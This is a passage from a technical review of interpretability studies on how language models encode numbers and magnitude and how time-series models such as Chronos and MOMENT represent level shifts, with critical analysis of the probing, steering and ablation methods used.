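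Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the models use the helix. They gave a model an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's hidden state with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. In GPT-J it rose by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state and 6.13 for a nine-dimensional approximation of it from principal component analysis. A later section on addition experiments covers how the models combine two helices into a sum.

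The helix did worse than the nine-dimensional summary on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the representation of numbers may contain structure that the helix misses.

### Sine waves in ordinary sentences

Those experiments used bare numbers or arithmetic prompts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, took numbers from about 700,000 passages on times, arithmetic, medicine and cooking, and probed six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Their probe gives each candidate number $r$ from 0 to 999 a score, and the highest score wins:

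$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_k a_k \sin(\phi_k + f_k r)\,(W h)_k$$

The probe learns the matrix $W$ and the amplitude $a_k$, phase $\phi_k$ and frequency $f_k$ of each wave, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark chose four periods in advance. Its accuracy on numbers absent from its training data was above 90% for most layers and models, and most of the weak results came from the first and last layers.

In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts generalized poorly to ordinary sentences. An encoding of numbers that looks universal when tested on a list of bare numerals may therefore be partly specific to that format.

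This is good evidence that models use a common code for numerals across subjects. But the probe's correct answer is the written number, whatever its unit. It is 17 for both "17 minutes" and "17 grams", and it is 2 and 120 for the two ways of writing the same duration at the start of this section. A feature built on this code would detect particular numerals, which feature 1712 doesn't seem to do. It is also hard to see how such a code would carry over to binned input, where the same value can have a different token in every window.

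Štefánik and colleagues extended the method to other ordered words. In each model it placed 6 of the 7 weekdays and 11 of the 12 months correctly. It did worse on the words "one" to "ten", with 5 to 8 correct in most models. The errors on weekdays and months were always in the first position, even when the researchers reversed the order, so they suspect a blind spot in the probe. The results show the same type of structure in weekdays and numbers. But because the researchers fitted a new probe for each set of words, we can't tell from these results whether Tuesday and 2 lie along the same directions.

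Sinusoidal codes are also not quite universal. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the probe, found that the input embeddings of OLMo 2 32B deviate from the pattern. (An input embedding is a token's vector before the first layer.)

### The same spectrum with different structure

Štefánik and colleagues also compared models by their spectra, which measure how strongly each frequency is present in the embeddings of numbers. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model, but a matching spectrum can be misleading as evidence of a common code.

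In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of text and examined their embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. The embeddings from every network had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Older word embeddings also had spikes at these periods, as did a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text.

They then trained linear probes to recover each number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer (the architecture of most current language models) scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored near 0 on both, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

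Fu and colleagues prove that a probe cannot beat chance if the embeddings have no power at the relevant period and its harmonics, but that it can still perform near chance however much power they have there. A small example, built in the same way as their proof, shows how. Suppose a model represents every number by a position on a line, and we want to separate even numbers from odd ones with a single cut.

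| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 3 | 0.001 | 3.001 | 0.002 | 3.002 |
| Second model | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

In both models, the odd numbers lie on average 3 units further along the line than the even ones, so both models have the same power at period 2. In the first model, a cut at 1.5 separates odd from even perfectly. In the second, no single cut separates them, because odd and even numbers alternate along most of the line.

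Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, which destroyed any connection between a number and its context. The transformer still showed the spikes, but its probes performed no better than chance. When the researchers instead swapped numbers between passages, so that number sequences stayed intact but no longer matched the surrounding words, the score for division by 10 fell from 85 to 29.

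Štefánik and colleagues' accuracy on unseen numbers is therefore much stronger evidence for their case than the agreement on 63 frequencies, since an LSTM-like code could produce that agreement without the accuracy. Likewise, if text and time series produced hidden states with the same spectrum, the model might still be able to read a property from one and not from the other.

### Size on a logarithmic line

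The main candidate for a code that represents size is a logarithmic one, in which pairs of numbers with the same ratio are the same distance apart, so 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) looked for a logarithmic number line by reducing hidden states to one dimension.

Cacioli, whose study is discussed below, presents the literature as divided between logarithmic and linear spacing, and places *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) on the linear side. But the probes in that paper predicted $\log_2(x)$ in every experiment. "Linearly" in the title means that a linear function of the hidden state predicts this logarithm, so the two sides are closer than Cacioli's division suggests.

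Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested logarithmic probes across notations, using pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They trained linear probes to predict $\log_2$ of a number from the hidden state at its last token. In Mistral 7B, a probe trained on both notations reached an $R^2$ above 0.998 on new synthetic examples. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) The typical error was 2.3% of the number's value.

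On text from scientific papers, $R^2$ fell to 0.51 and the typical error rose to 19%, so the probe might estimate 17 as 14 or 20. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play many roles in papers, and that the model may represent these roles in different parts of the hidden state. If so, no single direction represents magnitude in that text.

The figure of 0.998 is also weaker evidence of a common code than it seems. Suppose that a model represents decimals along one direction $u$ and scientific notation along another direction $v$ at right angles to it:

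$$h_{\text{decimal}} = \log_2(x)\,u, \qquad h_{\text{scientific}} = \log_2(x)\,v$$

A probe trained on both decimals and scientific notation can learn the direction $u + v$, which gives the right answer for either notation even though the two codes have nothing in common. A probe trained only on decimals would learn $u$ and output 0 for every number in scientific notation.

Yuchi and colleagues report the test that distinguishes these cases only in a footnote, but its results are the most informative in the paper for anybody interested in shared features. The probe trained on decimals scored an $R^2$ of 0.56 on scientific notation, and the one trained on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. Both scores would be around zero or below if the model used entirely separate codes for the two notations, and should be close to 0.998 if it used one common code. Mistral 7B apparently falls between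 these cases.

The models also use this information poorly. Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of the model with feature 1712, answered 70% of the cross-notation comparisons correctly, while a probe on its hidden states picked the larger number 98.9% of the time. Mistral 7B answered 50% correctly, which is chance level. Adding the comparison probe's error to the finetuning loss raised the average accuracy of seven finetuned models from 91.6% to 94.8%. Adding a magnitude probe's error did not improve accuracy.

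Yuchi and colleagues did not include units. They point out that 5 miles is more than 50 metres even though 5 is less than 50, and that 50 metres and 50 kilograms can't be compared.

### Numbers, durations and distances

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, did include units, and registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. In human perception, Weber's law is that the smallest difference a person can notice is proportional to the size of the things compared, so telling 100 grams from 110 is about as hard as telling 1,000 from 1,100. A logarithmic code would produce this pattern.

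The two main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Cacioli put each number, duration or distance into several carrier sentences (five for the numbers), averaged the resulting hidden states, and measured how far apart each pair of averages was. Cacioli then checked whether the distances between averages followed the differences between the values themselves or between their logarithms.

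| | Numbers | Durations | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values tested | 26, from 1 to 1,000 | 19, from 1 second to 1 year | 14, from 1 metre to 1,000 km |
| Layers where logarithmic beat linear, Llama | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Layers where logarithmic beat linear, Mistral | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Correct comparisons, Llama | 78.5% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| Correct comparisons, Mistral | 74.8% | 47.1% | 50.0% |

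Cacioli compared logarithmic and linear patterns across two models, three domains and 16 layers. The logarithmic pattern fitted the measured distances better in all 96 combinations, and its rank correlation with those distances ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. "Log-compressed" is a safer description than "logarithmic" because a somewhat less compressed curve fitted durations better in 9 of Llama's 16 layers and 4 of Mistral's. Numbers showed the same geometry in the version of Llama without instruction tuning and, with a looser fit, in Qwen2.5 7B.

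Cacioli also analysed six million whole numbers from web text and found that small numbers are far more frequent than large ones, in roughly the proportions that would make a logarithmic code efficient. That would explain why the models all have this geometry. But nobody has changed the distribution of numbers in the training text to see whether the geometry changes with it.

The lower half of the table shows how well the models picked the larger of two quantities. A typical pair of numbers was "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Both models performed at chance on durations and distances.

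Cacioli's title for this result is "geometry without competence". I would be wary of it, or at least of half of it.

The durations and distances came in mixed units, so a model had to compare, say, 1 year with 200 days. This requires converting units as well as comparing sizes, so a model might fail only because it converted the units incorrectly.

Cacioli had foreseen the problem and planned a check. It compared the hidden states of equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, with those of different quantities in the same unit. The hidden states of the equal quantities were less alike. Under the registered plan, this result required a second run with all durations in seconds and all distances in metres. Cacioli did not do the second run, reasoning that both models were at chance anyway. But the run was meant to find out why they were at chance, and Cacioli concedes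 that omitting it weakens the claim.

The check also casts doubt on the geometry for durations and distances. The hidden state came from the last token of each expression, which in "5 minutes" is presumably the unit. One second, one minute, one hour and one day are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, since their base-10 logarithms in seconds are 0, 1.8, 3.6 and 4.9. A model that represented only the order of the unit words, and not the numerals, would therefore produce a fairly good logarithmic pattern. This problem doesn't affect numbers without units.

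Mistral's comparisons are hard to interpret for another reason. It scored 50% even on pairs of ordinary numerals such as 47 and 83, which Cacioli attributes to a missing link between the model's representation of size and its answers. The wording of the prompt seems a more likely cause, because both models scored above 97% in the intervention experiment, which also began with pairs of numerals. Llama got 99.9% of the plain numerals right, so its failure on durations and distances is more meaningful than Mistral's.

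### The intervention on magnitude

Cacioli then tested whether the models use the geometry when they compare numbers. He took a direction in the hidden states from a probe trained to predict the logarithm of a number. He added this direction at several strengths while the model compared two numbers, and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. Ten random directions of the same size served as the control.

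In layer 5 of Llama, the magnitude direction changed the probability by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.1 times as much as the random directions. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was 1.2. The paper gives two sizes for this late effect (0.1 and 1.1 percentage points), but both are smaller than the early one. Cacioli concludes that the comparison does not happen in the layers with the clearest geometry.

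That may be right for Llama, but in Mistral the ratios differed little, at 2.9 in an early layer and 2.3 in a late one. The experiment was also exploratory, because the registered version used plain numerals, which the models handled so well that the intervention had almost nothing to change. The probe had only 26 numbers to fit in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many directions would have fitted perfectly. Cacioli confirmed that the chosen direction roughly matched the main axis along which the numbers vary, but did not try others.

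The 96 cells cover layers 16 to 31, which excludes Llama's layer 5. The intervention used only numbers, so the study provides no evidence that any direction for duration or distance affects what a model does.

### One curve in three domains

Cacioli measured distances only within each domain (numbers from numbers, durations from durations), so the table cannot show whether models have a general sense of magnitude. If a model stored the logarithms of numbers, durations and distances along three perpendicular directions, all three domains would show the same curve, but a probe trained on numbers would give the same answer for a second and a year. The two notations raised the same problem, but here the decisive test is missing.

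Cacioli did not train a probe on one domain and test it on another. Neither did Yuchi and colleagues, who changed the notation, or Štefánik and colleagues, who changed the type of text. Durations would be a natural first choice for such a test, but they should all be in one unit, because otherwise a failure could again be due to conversion.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, come closer to isolating magnitude in one respect, because their prompts contain no numerals. They asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and predicted the model's answer from the hidden state at the name. The fit was good for birth year, death year, population, latitude and longitude ($R^2$ of at least 0.79), and weaker for elevation (0.43). Moving the hidden state along a direction for birth year changed the answer from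 1902 to 1929, 1957 and other later years. So a model can represent a quantity in a usable form before any digits appear. But they fitted separate directions for each property, and a good fit for both population and birth year doesn't mean that the model's representations of large populations and late births have anything in common. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) also looks for subspaces for particular attributes (birth year, death year and latitude).

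*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examines how models compare quantities with different units. A later section discusses it with other intervention studies.

### Breaks in the number line

A smooth curve through 26 well-spread numbers can also miss irregularities between neighbouring numbers. *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (2026) examined embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, which turn a piece of text into a single vector. A linear probe recovered the numbers with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. However, the main axes of variation in the vectors explained only a minor share of the differences between them, so most of those differences had little to do with a simple number line. Both measures got worse as the numbers gained decimal places, although extra decimals hardly change a number's size.

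For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, an $R^2$ of 0.95 still allows a typical error of about 65, which is small enough to detect a jump from 100 to 800 but not one from 100 to 110. The probed representations are not the hidden states of a model that predicts text, so the figures may not carry over to Qwen3-0.6B. But time series in decimal form contain many long decimals, and the finding is a reason not to assume that a text model receives them as points on a smooth line.

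Text-predicting models also have breaks in how they represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp discontinuity at 100 in GPT-J's main axis of variation, which is one reason they studied only numbers below 100. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, studied such breaks in six models. At both 10 and 100, a logarithmic pattern of distances between numbers fit better in every layer of the main analysis with a fixed extra distance between numbers with different digit counts. The fit improved little or not at all at 15 and 150, where the digit count stays the same.

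Near 100, the break outweighs the logarithmic pattern. For numbers from 70 to 130, the plain logarithmic pattern reached a correlation of only 0.14 to 0.44 in the best layers of the five instruction-tuned models, and adding the extra distance raised this to between 0.32 and 0.68. In the earlier study, which used numbers from 1 to 1,000, size explained far more of the geometry than digit count. The two results are compatible because the logarithms of 70 and 130 are close together, which leaves more for digit count to explain. Differences in tokenization don't fully explain the break, since it also appeared at 10 in Llama, which has single tokens for both 9 and 10.

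On decimal strings, a feature that responds to longer numerals could be mistaken for a level-shift detector, because a level shift can add digits. A rise of 10 adds a digit when a series moves from 95 to 105, but not when it moves from 105 to 115. The series that activate feature 1712 most strongly jump from a low baseline to a high plateau, and without rescaling, such a jump will often add digits. This confusion could not arise with binned input, where every value is one token whatever its size.

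## Level shifts and other patterns inside models that read time series

A level shift is a relation among many values, so a model needs more than an exact code for single numbers to represent one. Researchers have looked for such patterns mostly in time-series foundation models, which are trained on series from many fields so that they can forecast series outside their training data. Most of this work uses Chronos, which receives binned values, or MOMENT, which receives short segments called patches.

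### Steering a flat line into a wave

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, generated artificial lines and sine waves, ran them through both models, and took the median hidden states of each group. At each layer $i$ they subtracted one median from the other, then added the difference to the hidden states of a constant series:

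$$S_i = M_i^{\text{wave}} - M_i^{\text{flat}}, \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \lambda S_i$$

The output began to oscillate. Differences based on rising series produced an upward trend, and a mixture of the two produced a rising wave. A strength of $\lambda = 1$ worked well for MOMENT, while Chronos required about 0.1. The change had to be made at every position in the series, because steering a single position did not have the intended effect.

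The later layers evidently act on the pattern in the hidden states, but it is less clear that the models have a separate direction for "periodic". When the input is flat, the hidden states are close to $M_i^{\text{flat}}$. Adding $S_i$ at full strength therefore brings the first steered layer close to $M_i^{\text{wave}}$, which is what the model would compute for a typical wave. The model should then output a wave, however it represents periodicity internally. This objection is weaker for Chronos, because adding a tenth of the difference was enough.

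Level shifts were not among the patterns Wiliński and colleagues studied. They also trained probes on individual patches and found that MOMENT's first and last patches were enough to tell rising series from falling ones. A level shift also makes the end of a series differ from its beginning, so a probe on those patches might mistake the shift for a trend.

### Seven artificial patterns

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo included level shifts among the seven patterns they used to probe Chronos and MOMENT. They tested each probe on the 20% of series they had not used to fit it.

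| Pattern | How a series is generated | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one, plus noise | the fraction |
| Level shift | noise, with a constant added from one moment on | size and time of the shift |
| Random walk | each value is the previous one plus a small drift and noise | the drift |
| Trend | a straight slope plus noise | the slope |
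| Variance shift | noise whose spread changes at one moment | time of the change |
| Sum of waves | several sine waves plus noise | frequency |
| Warped wave | a sine wave stretched and squeezed along the time axis | frequency |

Probe errors were low for autoregression, trends and level shifts. For most patterns, the error stopped falling after about the second layer. Variance shifts became easier to read with depth, and according to the abstract, the timing of changes is also found in the deeper layers. The two wave patterns were the hardest to read. Chronos gave better results than MOMENT on all seven patterns.

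Pandey and colleagues then combined patterns, for example by adding a level shift to a sum of waves. They report in their abstract that probes perform worse on such mixtures, but the results they present are for a different measurement. They added the averaged hidden states for two separate patterns and compared the sum with the averaged hidden states for the mixture. In Chronos, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) was close to 1 in most layers.

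Cosine similarity could be high even if the patterns don't combine by simple addition. Suppose that every series gives a vector with a common part of length 10 and, at right angles to it, a pattern-specific part of length 1. If the mixture's specific part is unrelated to those of its two ingredients, the cosine similarity is still 0.99. They also measured relative distance, on which a good score is harder to get this way. The combination of waves and a level shift fitted much worse than the others on that measure, so level shifts are among the patterns for which simple addition is least reliable.

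### Patterns that are already readable in the raw series

The probe results for level shifts may depend little on what the models learned. The artificial series start from an average of zero, so the average of the last few values is a good estimate of the size of the shift, and a linear probe could compute it from the raw values. Pandey and colleagues compared layers and models with one another, but not with the raw series.

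It is also uncertain what a probe for jump size measures, because MOMENT normalizes each series and never receives the jump's absolute size. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the shift comes halfway through the window, a jump of 10 gives levels of about −0.98 and +0.98 after z-scoring, with noise of 0.20. A jump of 20 gives levels of about −1.00 and +1.00, with noise of 0.10. The levels are nearly the same, so the main difference is the noise. A probe that distinguishes these two jumps must be using the size of the shift relative to the noise.

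In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) ran the missing comparison for other properties. They studied Toto, a forecasting model for measurements from computer systems, such as request delays and disk usage. They compared linear probes on its hidden states with models trained directly on the raw input and with probes on a Toto with random weights. The scores are macro F1, which combines the share of a class's cases that a classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct, then averages the result over the classes. A perfect score is 1.

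| Property | Toto's hidden states | Best model on raw input | Toto with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval, short or medium | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Type of measurement | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Part of the computer system | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Number of parallel series | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

Only the first two properties were easier to recover from the hidden states than from the input. The last gap arises partly because some of the raw-input models had direct access to the number of series. Mavani and colleagues also probed MOMENT for several kinds of movement, including bursts and changes in the average from one stretch to the next. Its hidden states did about as well as six simple statistics of the most recent patch, which is a reason to be cautious about the level-shift probes on the same model.

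They also tested whether Toto uses the information that a probe reads from its hidden states. They replaced part of a calm series' hidden states with those of a bursty series, which raised the burstiness predicted by the probe. This did not make the forecasts consistently burstier than using hidden states from a randomly chosen series did. The probe was weak ($R^2$ of about 0.1), so the experiment provides little evidence about properties that a probe reads well.

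*Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied properties that are much easier to read, such as the slope of a trend and the frequency of a wave. The researchers gave nine forecasting models pairs of series that had the same noise but differed in one property. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, a linear probe recovered the property almost as well as an ideal observer that knew how the series had been generated. Yet the models' forecasts typically changed by only 0.46 times as much as that observer's would, and in three models they moved in the wrong direction when the slope changed.

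Yang and colleagues could produce the right change in the forecast by editing the hidden states directly, but the natural change in the input had mostly moved the hidden states in another direction. So a successful steering experiment shows what output a model can be made to produce, but the model may respond differently when the pattern is in its input.

None of the properties they describe is a level shift, and their main score could not assess one. The score subtracts the average from each change in the forecast to allow for a constant offset, but a good forecast should show a constant offset after a lasting jump.

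### A thousand features labelled "level shift"

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders at six points in Chronos-T5-Large and labelled the features afterwards, whereas a probe starts with a property the researcher has chosen. The model has 24 encoder blocks, which process the past values, and 24 decoder blocks, which generate the forecast. Each sparse autoencoder had 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active at a time.

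Mishra labeled each feature by correlating its activity on artificial series with the known properties of those series. The ten named labels were upward and downward level shifts, upward and downward trends, high and low frequency, high and low volatility, seasonality, and noise. Features with no strong correlation got an eleventh label, "unknown". About 17% of all features received a named label.

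Mishra then switched off features one at a time on electricity-transformer data and recorded the change in the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for forecasts that give a range of possible outcomes. All 392 ablations increased the CRPS, meaning the forecasts got worse. In a separate run, Mishra switched off increasing numbers of features together.

| Encoder block (numbered from 0) | 5 | 11 | 23 | 23, longer run |
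|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Upward level shift" features | 66 | 1,024 | 1,097 | same |
| "Downward level shift" features | 46 | fewer than 10 | 210 | same |
| Features ablated singly | 64 | 64 | 64 | 200 |
| Median rise in CRPS | 0.95 | 1.26 | 2.98 | 2.37 |
| Largest rise in CRPS | 26.32 | 38.61 | 11.65 | 2.44 |
| CRPS, from one feature removed to all removed | 7.05 to 21.54 | 2.61 to 25.32 | 3.62 to 2.73 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

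Mishra concludes that the middle of the encoder specializes in detecting change, and that Chronos relies on abrupt changes more than on periodic patterns.

The labels alone don't support this very well. Features that detect changes in level should appear for both upward and downward shifts, but block 11 has over a thousand for upward shifts and fewer than ten for downward ones. It also has 220 features for upward trends and only 16 for downward ones. Many of these features might simply respond to high values, which occur after the jump in an upward shift and towards the end of a rising trend, and the available labels did not include "high value".

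The number of labelled features also closely follows the number of active ones. Mishra reports that 4.8% of features were active at block 5, 23.3% at block 11 and 54.0% at block 23. The labelled shares were 4.9%, 25.8% and 59.8%. Nearly every active feature seems to have correlated with something on the list, so the larger variety of labels in the last block may mean only that more of its features are active.

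### Why every ablation made the forecast worse

A result of 392 out of 392 is suspicious, especially because Mishra estimated the scores from only four or eight sampled forecasts per series. If some features had little or no effect, chance should have improved a few of the scores.

The procedure suggests an explanation. To switch off feature $j$, Mishra encoded the hidden state, set that feature to zero, decoded the result and put it back into the model. This replaces the whole hidden state with an imperfect reconstruction. If the comparison is with the untouched model, as the description suggests, the measured change has two parts:

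$$\Delta_j = (\text{CRPS}_{\text{rebuilt}} - \text{CRPS}_{\text{untouched}}) + (\text{CRPS}_{\text{without } j} - \text{CRPS}_{\text{rebuilt}})$$

The first part is the same for every feature, and only the second depends on $j$. Mishra does not describe a run with a complete reconstruction, which would separate the two parts.

In the longer run on block 23, the first part seems to account for almost all of the increase. The 200 single ablations raised the score by 2.37 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The score was 3.59 with one feature removed and 3.58 with all 200 removed. If each feature had separately contributed about 2.4, removing all 200 should have raised the score far more than removing one. Mishra suggests that the last block contains redundant features, some of them unhelpful for this dataset. That could explain why removing many features does no further harm, but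 not why removing any single one does so much.

In block 11, however, the same damage from every ablation can't explain both a median rise of 1.26 and a largest rise of 38.61, so some features there must matter much more than others. The single and joint ablations apparently used the same 64 features, since both selected them by decoder norm. Oddly, removing the most damaging feature alone raised the score by 38.61, while removing all 64 brought it only to 25.32. Block 5 shows the same reversal. Perhaps removing one large component unbalances the hidden state, and removing others partly corrects this. Whatever the reason, the damage from a single ablation does not measure how much the forecast depends on the information in that feature.

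The ablations also do not show that level-shift features are especially important. Mishra chose which features to ablate by decoder norm and does not report the label of the one whose removal did the most damage. Block 11 contains many features labelled as level shifts and features whose removal does great damage, but these may be different features.

A random-feature control like the one in Fujisawa and Kondo's *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) would help. They averaged the damage over ten random sets of features, each the same size as the chosen set. For Chronos, the same control would compare the features labelled as level shifts with equally many random features of similar strength, all measured against the complete reconstruction. If Chronos uses the labelled features to handle level shifts, removing them should do more damage than removing the random sets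 on series that contain a shift, and little or no extra damage on series without one.

### A small forecaster that may not need packed features

Sparse autoencoders are useful mainly when a model packs its features together, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) questions whether forecasting requires superposition. The study trained a single-layer version of PatchTST, a forecasting transformer, separately on each of eight standard datasets. Its forecasts were broadly comparable to the published results of a three-layer version, but clearly worse on road traffic.

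Yıldırım trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the intermediate values inside that layer's feed-forward part. The smallest had half as many features as there were values, and the largest had four times as many. When forecasts were made from the autoencoders' reconstructions, the average difference in error between the smallest and the largest was only 0.214%. If the model had packed many features together, the largest autoencoder should have separated more of them and produced better forecasts.

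Multiplying the most active features by five also had little effect, moving the forecasts by about 0.03 on average, while the model's average error on most of the datasets was between 0.2 and 0.5. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a forecasting model can therefore help reconstruct its internal values but have little influence on its output.

This does not contradict the results for Chronos, which has 710 million parameters and has to forecast series from many fields. A model trained only on electricity use or only on the weather may have few features to store. Yıldırım examined one component of a small network and made no claim about larger models. Still, accurate forecasts on these datasets don't seem to require a rich set of pattern features, which removes one reason to expect such a set in every forecaster.

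### Language models that receive a series as digits

A language model given a series as text could in principle represent its patterns with features that it also uses for prose. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested how much such models represent about a series and whether their answers reflect it. They used six classification datasets. In one, the model must tell desktop computers from laptops by their electricity use over 24 hours. The others involve muscle responses, two sets of body movements, whale calls and radio signals from lightning.

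They gave the model each series as spaced digits, as a plot, or as both. The prompt described the task and asked a multiple-choice question. They recorded the model's answer and, at every layer, trained a logistic-regression probe on the hidden state at that prompt's last token. Three of the five models could read plots: versions of Llama (11 billion parameters), Mistral (24 billion) and Qwen (32 billion). Gemma 2 and GPT-oss received only digits. The table gives the average F1 over the six datasets.

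| Model | Digits, answer | Digits, probe | Digits and plot, answer | Digits and plot, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.21 | 0.60 | – | – |
| GPT-oss | 0.20 | 0.47 | – | – |
| Llama with random weights | – | 0.57 | – | 0.58 |

All the prompted answers scored below 0.30, the score for uniform guessing, while the probes scored far above it. Schumacher and colleagues conclude that the models represent much more about the series than their answers show.

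Much of the gap may instead be because the probe learned from labelled examples, whereas the model had to answer without any. A model could represent two patterns of electricity use well without knowing which belongs to laptops. Giving the models two examples per class didn't consistently help, but two examples are far fewer than a full training set.

A probe on the hidden states of the Llama with random weights reached 0.57 from digits alone, better than the pretrained Llama and almost as good as Mistral. On the muscle recordings, the pretrained Llama scored 0.87 and the random one scored 0.86. An untrained network still mixes the digits into its final hidden state, and a classifier trained on labelled examples can find useful differences in that mixture. Qwen and Gemma did better than this baseline, but the only untrained network was a Llama, so some of their lead may come from size or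 architecture.

When given both digits and a plot, all three pretrained models beat the untrained one, and Llama's advantage appeared from about the fifth layer. This is better evidence that pretraining helps, although part of it comes from the image. The evidence is weak for decimal strings alone, the input format used for the original Qwen3-0.6B in the crosscoder study.

The datasets have no label for level shifts either. Schumacher and colleagues suspect the probes rely on simple cues such as the range of values, steady trends and repetition. A jump in electricity use could help a probe identify a desktop computer, but so could the computer's average consumption, and the probe's score would not show which cue it used.

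The direct evidence on level shifts therefore comes from Chronos and MOMENT, where probes can detect the shifts and some features correlate with them. Neither model takes text as input, so none of their features can be active on it. The language models in the classification study can read prose, but the researchers fitted and tested the probes only on series. Those probes may use directions that are inactive when the model reads about a reservoir or a rise in rent. Roger and colleagues found feature 1712 by applying one set of features to both text and series, but they did not test it on artificial series with known level shifts.

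## Comparing text and time-series representations as a whole

Roger and colleagues' main claim is about hidden states as a whole, and feature 1712 is a small part of their case. They argue that as a language model reads a passage, its hidden states change from token to token in ways that already resemble the movements of real time series. If so, finetuning on binned series adds little new structure and mostly teaches the model which existing directions to use. They call this inherited structure a manifold, meaning a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it.

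Their evidence comes from converting text into time series with the original model, and from comparing training runs that started from pretrained weights with runs that started from random ones. These experiments bear on whether training on text gives a model anything useful for time series. They don't isolate individual features, so they can't show what feature 1712 represents.

### Turning Wikipedia passages into series

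Roger and colleagues ran 1,920 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens through the original Qwen3-0.6B, whose weights they kept frozen. At each token they joined the hidden states from all 28 layers into one vector $h_t$ of 28,672 numbers. A single linear map then turned that vector into one value:

$$\hat{y}_t = w^{\top} h_t + b$$

The same $w$ and $b$ apply at every token of every passage, so each passage becomes a series of 512 values, which they z-scored.

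The passages weren't paired with real series, so targets had to be chosen during training. Each training step drew 128 windows from a bank of 10,000 real ones, found the window closest to a passage's current output, and adjusted $w$ and $b$ to bring the output closer to it. A second term in the loss penalized outputs that had similar frequencies, because otherwise the map could have turned every passage into the same easily matched curve.

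After training, they found each passage's nearest neighbour among all 10,000 windows. The 1,920 passages matched 686 different windows, with an average squared error of 0.67. The error was 0.72 on 1,000 passages not used in training, so the map had not just memorized its training text.

These errors are easier to judge as correlations. A z-scored series has a mean of 0 and an average squared value of 1, so for two such series with correlation $r$,

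$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2 = 1 + 1 - 2r = 2(1 - r)$$

An average error of 0.67 thus corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.67 (the matching numbers are a coincidence), and an error of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of 0.64. These are the correlations after searching 10,000 candidates for the best match.

Two series can easily have a correlation of 0.67 even if they contain different kinds of pattern. The earlier examples of a level shift and a trend (2, 2, 2, 2, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9) have a correlation of 0.87, or an error of 0.25, which is as good as the average of the four best matches in the experiment. Two level shifts have a correlation of only 0.58 if one comes halfway through the window and the other a quarter of the way through. So a typical match doesn't establish that the passage's curve and the real series contain the same kind of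 pattern.

Roger and colleagues repeated the experiment with a randomly initialized network, with random tokens instead of text, and with both changes, to find out what the pretrained weights and the text each contributed. The errors in this table are averages over the best 4, 54 or 200 distinct matches in each condition.

| Weights and input | Distinct matches, as stated in the main text | Error, best 4 | Error, best 54 | Error, best 200 |
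|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, Wikipedia | 686 (36% of passages) | 0.254 | 0.350 | 0.441 |
| Random, Wikipedia | 54 (2.8%) | 0.383 | 0.721 | 0.971 |
| Pretrained, random tokens | 4 (0.2%) | 0.330 | – | – |
| Random, random tokens | not stated | 0.412 | 0.755 | 1.004 |

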